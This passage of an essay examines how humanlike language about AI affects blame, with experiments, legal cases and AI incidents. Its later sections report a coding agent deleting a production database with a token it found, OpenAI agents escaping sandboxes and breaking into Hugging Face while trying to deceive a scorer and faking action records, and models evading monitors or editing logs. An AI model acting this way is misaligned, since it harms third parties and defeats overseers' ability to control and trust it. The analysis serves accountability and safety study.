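The descriptions worked, though modestly. Tay's persona raised perceived mind from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 7, and Tony's raised it from 2.1 to 3.0. The effects on blame were as follows, with the plain AI first and the humanlike one second:

| Party | Study 1 (share) | Study 2, Tay (rating from 1 to 7) | Study 3, Tony (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.8% | 2.4 → 3.0 | 5.8% → 10.2% |
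| Programmers | 40.5% | 5.8 → 6.1 | 22.5% → 25.4% |
| Company | 34.8% | 5.6 → 6.0 | 29.5% → 23.2% |
| Government | 16.9% | 5.0 → 5.2 | 11.2% → 11.1% |
| AI management team | Not included | Not included | 31.0% → 30.1% |

Both personas increased blame of the AI, but only Tony's reduced blame of the company. In the Tay experiment, where people could blame each party as much as they liked, blame ratings for the company and the programmers rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance.

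The Tony experiment is weak evidence that blame on the company fell. Joo used a one-sided test, which checks for a change in only one direction and so makes a result easier to call significant. Such a test requires a prediction made in advance, and Joo had not predicted which party would escape blame. With an ordinary two-sided test, neither the fall in blame on the company nor the rise in blame on the AI would have been significant at the usual 5% level.

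The two versions of each story also differed in more than perceived mind. In one version of Tony's story, readers learned that he could make intentional decisions, which would be a fair reason to blame him if it were true. Tay's hobbies are irrelevant to vaccines, but the wording changed along with them. In one version "Tay determined the order" of vaccination, while in the other people used a program to determine it. That difference in grammar might be enough to change whom readers blame.

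### "Dr. A.I. made an error"

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, separately tested whether grammar affects who is held responsible. Earlier research on accidents caused by people gave them reason to expect that it does. That research found that readers blame a woman more, and hold her liable for more money, if a story says that she toppled a candle than if it says that the candle toppled.

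One study used a story in which a language model called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home remedy for the common cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. One version describes the AI as an agent that "tried to provide" good advice and then "made an error". In the other version, a company designed Dr. A.I. to provide advice, and a dangerous recommendation "was generated" by it. The study included answers from 122 students, who each read one version and then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

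The wording barely changed the average ratings. The AI scored 50 when the wording described it as acting and 49 when it was described as the instrument. The company scored 72 and 69, respectively, though Petersen and Almor had predicted the opposite pattern.

They did find effects once they accounted for how much experience the students said they had with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story made it the actor, and students with more experience did not. This is plausible, because people who know little about a system have less knowledge to check a description against. But nearly all the students were beginners (half rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100), so even the more experienced group was not very experienced.

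The paper also concludes that the active wording led participants at every level of experience to hold the company less responsible, but the data do not support this. The conclusion rests on a statistical model in which the effect of the wording varies with experience. In such a model, the figure for wording normally describes only people at one level of experience. The plain averages show no reduction.

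*Exploring Responsibility Attribution* also gives reason to doubt that humanised language affects blame. In the experiment's story, an adviser on a healthcare platform gave wrong advice that cost a user money. Describing an AI adviser in humanised or mechanical language had no significant effect on blame, though people did blame AI advisers more than human ones.

A firmer result in Petersen and Almor's data is that students with less experience of AI held Dr. A.I. more responsible. The quarter with the least experience gave it an average of 60 for responsibility, and the quarter with the most gave it 34. The overall average of 49 describes hardly any of the students, because they disagreed sharply. The most common rating was zero, which 16 students chose, but 11 gave the full 100. Some students seem to have thought that software can't be responsible for anything, and others that Dr. A.I.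 was entirely responsible.

### Losing money to a robot

In these stories, the AI had plainly done something wrong. Often it is less clear whether the machine or its user caused the failure, and people may then blame the machine less if they see agency in it. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a game played for small sums of money.

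In each round, the player and a partner separately chose between "I want more" and "I will give it over to my partner". If only one asked for more, that one got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked for more, each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything. The 48 participants, all Japanese and in their twenties, played ten rounds with a person, ten with a small robot and ten with a computer.

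The researchers falsely told participants that previous players had earned 500 yen on average. All three partners asked for more six times out of ten, in random order, so every participant fell short of 500 yen. Afterwards, participants rated how much they and their partner had each caused the shortfall and how responsible each was for it. The researchers subtracted participants' ratings of themselves from their ratings of their partner.

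People who saw more agency in the robot held it less responsible relative to themselves (a correlation of −0.43), while those who saw more capacity for experience in it held it more responsible (0.34). Kawai and colleagues suggest that people doubt a capable robot would cause a bad result in the game, so they blame their own choices. They may think a robot with feelings acted selfishly because it wanted to.

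The first result seems to contradict Gray and colleagues' finding that people think characters with more agency deserve more punishment, but the two studies differed in whether people knew the cause of the harm. Gray and colleagues told people that the character had caused a death, while people in the robot game had to work out the cause themselves. "Agency" in the game also mostly meant thinking, planning and remembering, which are reasons to expect good play. Seeing agency in a machine can therefore make people less likely to think it caused a failure, but more likely to blame it once they are sure it did. In the 2014 driving simulator, where another driver clearly caused the crash, giving the autonomous car a name and voice also reduced blame.

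For the computer, Kawai and colleagues found no significant link between perceived mind and responsibility. They think people apply this kind of reasoning only to machines that look somewhat human. But the computer's correlations pointed in the same directions as the robot's, and with 48 people the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The study also didn't vary perceived agency, so people who found the game hard may both have blamed themselves and been more impressed by the robot.

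### Moved or merely added

Someone can blame a machine more for a harm without blaming the people involved any less. If a surgeon and a nurse both fail to check a patient's name, each may be fully at fault, and blaming the nurse more is no reason to blame the surgeon less. Blame shifts from people to a machine only if someone who comes to blame the machine more also comes to blame the people less.

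Asking people to divide 100% of the blame hides this difference, because whatever they add for the AI has to come from somebody else. If we convert the average ratings in the Tay experiment into shares, counting the bottom of the scale as zero, the AI's share rises from about 9% to 12% when it becomes Tay. The company's share falls from 31.3% to 30.7%, even though participants on average blamed the company slightly more.

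This arithmetic explains only part of the result for Tony. If the AI's extra 4.4 points had come from everyone else in proportion, the company would have lost about 1.4 points, but it lost 6.3. Some of the company's loss went to the programmer, who gained 2.8 points. The change may be a real shift towards those closest to the software, or just noise in a sample of 101.

Sometimes the total to be divided is fixed. If a court divides $10,000 of damages among several parties, or a board wants to dismiss only one person, holding one party more responsible means holding others less responsible. An angry customer can be furious with both the chatbot and the airline. Rating each party's blame separately is therefore a better guide to public anger, and dividing a fixed total of blame among them is a better guide to how a jury might divide damages.

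Beliefs about control probably also affect blame. People have reason to blame an AI's makers less if they think the makers could not have foreseen what it did, but more if they think the makers chose to release a system that nobody could control. Autonomy therefore doesn't automatically excuse the people behind a machine. Joo cites research in which people who saw a vehicle as more autonomous put more blame on its manufacturer or the government after an accident.

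People are also more likely to shift blame to AI when they have a stake in the outcome. Dong and Bocian, whom Joo also cites, found that people attributed responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. The participants in Joo's studies and in Petersen and Almor's had no such stake, and no company in the stories they read blamed its algorithm, as Stanford's leaders did. These experiments therefore show how bystanders assign blame when no one has offered them an excuse, but they didn't test whether blaming an algorithm works as one.

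### The nearest human

People can also blame someone who had little control over what the machine did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the pumps supplying it, which made the accident much worse. But no instrument showed them the water level directly, and they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident began.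 Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Here people blamed the operators because they thought the machine had worked well. This is almost the reverse of what Joo looked for, and people can assign blame this way without seeing the machine as an agent. Joo's last study fits the pattern in one respect, which is that the largest share of the blame went to the AI management team, which made the final decision about each video jointly with the algorithm. Giving the AI a name and a guitar hardly reduced that share.

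Elish also discusses a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

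The case only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could have stopped the car, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she had been looking at her phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But the board also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its test drivers poorly. The car's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving.

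Uber had given Vasquez the job of watching a system that nearly always works. People do this badly because it is tedious and their attention drifts, as it did among the professional testers who approved a dangerous command from Claude Code. It is reasonable to blame her for looking away, but blaming only her would leave the car and the job unchanged for the next safety driver.

Office workers can be in a similar position even when there has been no accident. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of their jobs, an AI system made a decision such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain and defend it. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one of them said. The researchers did not interview customers, so the study doesn't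 establish whom customers blame.

### "The machine did it" as a legal defence

Legal liability is different from the blame measured in these experiments. A company can be liable for a harm, meaning that it has to pay for it, whether or not anyone thinks badly of the company. A court also doesn't need to decide whether an AI system has goals. Dog owners, for example, pay for the damage their dogs do even though dogs have goals.

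Petersen and Almor mention that some companies have tried to avoid responsibility for what their AI systems tell people. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards. The airline's policy, given on another page of the website, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

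Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information given by its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site. Because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, it had to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

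The ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But its reasoning does not depend on how simple the chatbot was, because a more independent system on the same website would still have been giving information on the airline's behalf.

Under California's AB 316, defendants in civil lawsuits cannot argue in their defence that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

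AB 316 does not make these defendants liable for everything their systems do. Plaintiffs still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. For instance, an airline could not argue that its chatbot acted on its own, but it could try to show that a supplier had sold it a defective chatbot.

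The limits matter because a very autonomous system may also be hard to predict. A developer who is not allowed to argue that the AI acted by itself might still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and in some cases the two arguments will rest on much the same evidence. The second at least keeps attention on people, because the court has to ask what the developer knew and what tests it could have run.

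Officials can make the same point without a new law. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission has objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" when companies describe what their AI systems have done. The law could also recognise that some systems are more independent than others while still holding people responsible. SmarterArticles mentions a proposal from a group at Harvard to classify AI agents the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever has control.

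### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An incident in April 2026 shows that many parties can contribute to one harm. PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's main database. The agent was Cursor, which Information Age notes is made by Anysphere, and it was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

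On 24 April, the date in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an access token, which works like a password for programs. The agent found one in an unrelated file, where PocketOS had stored it for managing web addresses, and sent Railway a single command. In nine seconds, the command deleted the volume, which held the live database, and the backups were lost with it.

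The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Early reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describe the data as lost. But Railway later recovered the database, according to the company's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

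| Party | Part in the deletion | What could have prevented or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It looked for a token and deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | Asking first, or checking what the volume held |
| Anthropic | It supplied a model that took an irreversible step on a guess | Training the model to stop and ask in such cases |
| Anysphere | Its safeguards in Cursor did not stop the command | A block that works even when the model ignores its instructions |
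| Railway | Its system carried out the deletion at once, and the token allowed far more than PocketOS needed | The 48-hour delay that already applied to deletions on its dashboard |
| PocketOS | It kept a powerful token where the agent could find it, and its newest usable backup was three months old | Removing the token, or keeping recent backups elsewhere |

Crane and Railway disagree about what Railway's tokens allowed. Crane writes that every token had full powers and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway did not make it obvious which one to choose. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands like the one the agent sent. Tom's Hardware reads the company's account as an apparent admission of some blame.

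Several of these parts were necessary for the harm. Without the token, the agent could not have deleted anything, and with a 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have undone the deletion within minutes. When two failures are each necessary, there is no clear way to say what percentage of the harm each one caused. Blame in this case should mostly be added up rather than divided, because neither PocketOS's carelessness with the token nor the agent's conduct makes Railway's instant deletion any safer.

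Crane gave much weight to what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had "violated every principle" it had been given. Futurism warns that his account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened inside the model at the time. One detail of the reply is doubtful because the rule it quotes against destructive actions covers commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, not the deletion of a storage volume.

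The record of what the agent did is better evidence. The agent met an obstacle, searched outside its task for a workaround and used what it found, as a system does when it is trying to finish something. Nothing suggests that it wanted to harm PocketOS. Someone who expected such persistence would have kept powerful tokens where the agent could not access them.

Both companies described the AI system as an agent, but they also discussed the role of the companies involved. Crane writes that it acted "entirely on its own initiative", but he calls the incident a failure by Cursor and Railway and says he has contacted lawyers. He is an interested party and says much less about his own company's part. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", then calls it a "next word predictor machine" in the next sentence. His post also explains at length what Railway had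 to change. Headlines were simpler, such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

Suppose a car rental business in California sued PocketOS over the bookings it lost that Saturday. Under AB 316, PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, even if it had. PocketOS could still argue that it could not have foreseen what the token allowed, or that Railway and Anysphere were also at fault. The court might then divide the loss among the companies, but it could not assign any of it to the agent.

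## The agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the word "rogue"

At PocketOS, one agent did the damage in nine seconds. Less than three months later, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents spent more than two days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many headlines called the agents "rogue". Critics replied that calling them this attributes a will of its own to software and excuses the company that ran it.

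The incident is a good test of both over-attribution and under-attribution, because outside investigators could read what the agents wrote as they worked. Like the shutdown experiments, the investigation provides evidence about the agents but not about the people supervising them.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. Some found a way to exchange messages, escaped their environments, and broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out two days later.

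Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a "highly-persistent" research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

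Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers did not plan this, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. An agent with such a task could pass only by cheating, and many began looking for ways to do so.

### Why they attacked

An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the agents' goal as stealing solutions to the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed the same, according to a post of hers quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). She changed her mind when she learned that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, within hours of setting up the message board.

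The agents kept going because they were wrong about the scoring. They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the records of what they had written and done, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received a perfect score. Instead, they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

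Dennett's intentional stance works well here if the observer also attributes the mistaken belief to the agents. Someone who thought the agents wanted only the answers would have expected them to stop once they had the answers.

The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol list the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could give several reasons.

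| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol assigned each agent one main reason, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check this sorting in detail, and the two reasons overlap, since records of other attempts might also show how the scoring worked. Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them and were looking for something worth sharing.

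### Days of planning

One agent started the message board on the evening of 8 July. The next morning, it handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same task and much more computing time left. The newer agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents first became interested in Hugging Face on 9 July, when the first agent noticed a restricted dataset there that might be useful. Others took up the search for access, and the break-in followed two days later.

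Some agents agreed to help the others by running experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs. One agent concluded "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its prospects were already poor, although it still had a large budget.

This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a survival drive, and it does not quite fit the idea that each agent wanted only to pass its own test. One OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. The agents may also have treated requests on the board as instructions. The investigation did not cover how training shaped the behaviour, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

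Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner from a hacked system, because that would be manipulating a real person. The agent that had proposed the email obeyed the veto.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Others treated the message board as the proper authority. A supervisor therefore cannot count on one agent to report another, even when it has recognised that something is wrong.

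### Inferring motives from transcripts

The transcripts contained the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. The investigators also had a copy of the message board, so they could compare what an agent wrote to itself, what it told others and what it did next. To check how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and had Sol search for the agent behind each one. Sol found the agent for nearly all of the messages.

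Claims about the agents' motives are most convincing when the agents' reasoning matches their behaviour. In its reasoning, the agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments treated Hugging Face's network as a possible route to the machines running the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack, as we would expect if the attack was only a means to an end. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

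The transcripts also contain outbursts such as "OH MY GOD!", which one agent wrote when it discovered the board. These are weak evidence of feeling, because models learn to write from human text. The case for saying that the agents had aims depends on what they did over several days, not on these outbursts.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the reading to Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They report that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

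The investigators could not run the main research model themselves, and OpenAI restricted how much of the agents' reasoning they could quote. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. The investigators write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

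They also did not replay the incident with one condition changed. Researchers did this in the shutdown experiments to distinguish a wish to stay on from an effort to finish the task. A useful test would be to tell some agents, truthfully, that nobody would check their transcripts. If the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer, those told this should submit their flags without attacking the company.

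### Anthropic's second explanation

Anthropic did run tests of this kind on its own models, and the results changed its account of what had happened. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. At the time, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of a simulation.

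In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment that added a fourth case. The company said it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the first three incidents, often after changing the evidence the models saw.

| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | What happened in the reruns |
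|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Clearer signs of reality made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model | They were a copy of the whole internet, until it realised its mistake and stopped | It usually continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | It attacked significantly less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised this |

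The result for Mythos 5 suggests that the model did not just make an honest mistake. If it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, clearer signs that the situation was real should have made it stop more often. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were also much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic's other main finding is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

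Anthropic found no attempt in the four cases to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the assigned task. The company was judging its own product and has studied the fourth case less closely, but METR has agreed to investigate all four independently. The finding also does not cover an incident from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of Mythos 5. The institute's incident report, quoted by Techdirt, describes an agent that invented several identities to get malicious code approved and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

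OpenAI's agents tried to conceal some things. They often looked for ways around automated security checks, and in at least 96 transcripts they ran small, successful tests of faking the record of an agent's actions. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the faking was meant to fool the scorer, and they found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The company had made much the same error in July. Assuming that a system believes whatever it states is also misattribution, and it can lead a supervisor to overlook real harm.

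### The argument over "rogue"

Critics usually object that "rogue" draws attention away from the people who built and ran the system. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli argues that when companies describe their software in human terms, they remove accountability for flaws in its design, and that journalists add to the problem by repeating this language. She cites a warning from the Associated Press that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The AP advises journalists to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

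Navaroli compares the agents to a young relative who worked out how to get onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. She writes that the child had good pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", and had not gone "rogue". The comparison fits poorly with the Associated Press's warning, because a motivated child does want something. It fits her point about responsibility better, because adults often have to answer for what children do.

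Techdirt also calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but its article treats the agents' conduct as serious and reports researchers' calls to slow AI development. People can therefore object to the word without dismissing the behaviour.

Higgins (2026) goes further in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, saying that AI can neither think for itself nor act independently. He argues that "rogue" implies a system decided by itself to do something prohibited, whereas OpenAI had apparently not prohibited its agents from hacking. He was writing mainly about later disclosures that agents collecting data had broken into government databases.

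The argument about prohibition fails for the Hugging Face break-in, because each agent had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and one agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. The argument fits Anthropic's cases better, because the instructions there did not specify which systems were off limits.

Whether the agents acted independently depends on what "independently" means. They relied on OpenAI for their training, tasks and the computers they ran on. But there is no sign that any person chose Hugging Face as a target or planned the attack. Higgins himself describes goal-directed behaviour when he writes that without proper restrictions, "agents will attempt to complete data research tasks using whatever means are available".

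### Aims, conditions and responsibility

Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the agents pursued goals, who created the conditions for the attack, and who is accountable for it.

The agents pursued aims, in the sense that matters for oversight. They worked towards the same outcome for days, tried new methods when old ones failed and dropped some that no longer looked useful. Nobody has measured their goal-directedness with the kind of score described earlier, but we could predict little of this behaviour without referring to aims. A social media post quoted by Higgins calls such agents "botnets scanning for exploits, by design". But the operator of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, normally decides what it will attack, whereas OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

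"Rogue" is an over-attribution if it suggests that the agents had turned against OpenAI or wanted freedom. The transcripts mostly show them trying to pass a test OpenAI had set. A supervisor who feared a rebellion would have looked for hostility and found little. One who saw the agents as faulty tools might have fixed the known fault and restarted the test. One who expected them to try to pass by any available means would also have asked what they would do if the task were impossible.

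On 26 June, agents gained full control of an internal OpenAI system for distributing software, which they were also using to exchange messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI paused some tests, fixed the weakness and erased the messages, then approved a restart on 7 July. Within a day, agents were exchanging messages again. We would expect people to repair the fault and restart if they underestimated how persistently the agents would look for another route, though OpenAI's actions do not show what its staff believed about the agents.

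OpenAI also created most of the other conditions. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, allowed many to work for days and deliberately switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. Wijk and colleagues think those safeguards would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. ExploitGym's developers unintentionally contributed the impossible tasks.

A company can be responsible for agents that pursue aims, just as dog owners can be liable for what their dogs do. Its responsibility depends on what people did, what they could have known and what precautions they owed to others. If a company knows that its agents pursue tasks persistently, it has more reason to contain them, so evidence that the agents had aims can strengthen the case against it. Denying that they had aims could even help the company present the attack as a random malfunction.

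The critics also worry that readers will confuse these questions. The experiments on wording and blame only weakly support this worry, but journalists can easily guard against the confusion by answering two of the questions together. For example, they could write that OpenAI's agents attacked another company to learn about a test's scoring, and that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped them.

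### Holding the company to account

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, though it knew they were dangerous. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public, and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law. Attorney General Rob Bonta contrasted "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" with what he described as a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

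The same announcement refers to "hundreds of individual autonomous AI agents" and says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. Bonta can reject the "rogue" story while accepting that the agents acted autonomously, because his case is about what OpenAI knew and did. California still has to prove its allegations.

If AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, much may depend on whether the company could have foreseen the attack. The trouble in June and early July supports California's position. But the scale of the attack surprised even the investigators, and Cotra had expected to find that only a few agents had escaped. Still, a company can foresee that agents will look for a way out without foreseeing that 1,200 of them will organise.

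A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson has told AI companies that accountability for "rogue" AI lies with its human operators, not the tools, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*.

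Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson argued that the agency should not penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. That argument is compatible with holding OpenAI responsible for its agents. A customer who used Rytr to write fake reviews would have chosen to deceive people, but OpenAI was running its own agents and had no customer to blame.

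Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. Experts on a panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panel* had similar doubts.

Consumer protection law covers what a company's autonomous agents do, but Zweifel-Keegan thinks criminal hacking laws may not. Those laws generally require that a person intended to gain access, so if only the agents were trying to get into Hugging Face, prosecutors might find nobody with the necessary intent. A civil court could still hold OpenAI responsible for poor precautions.
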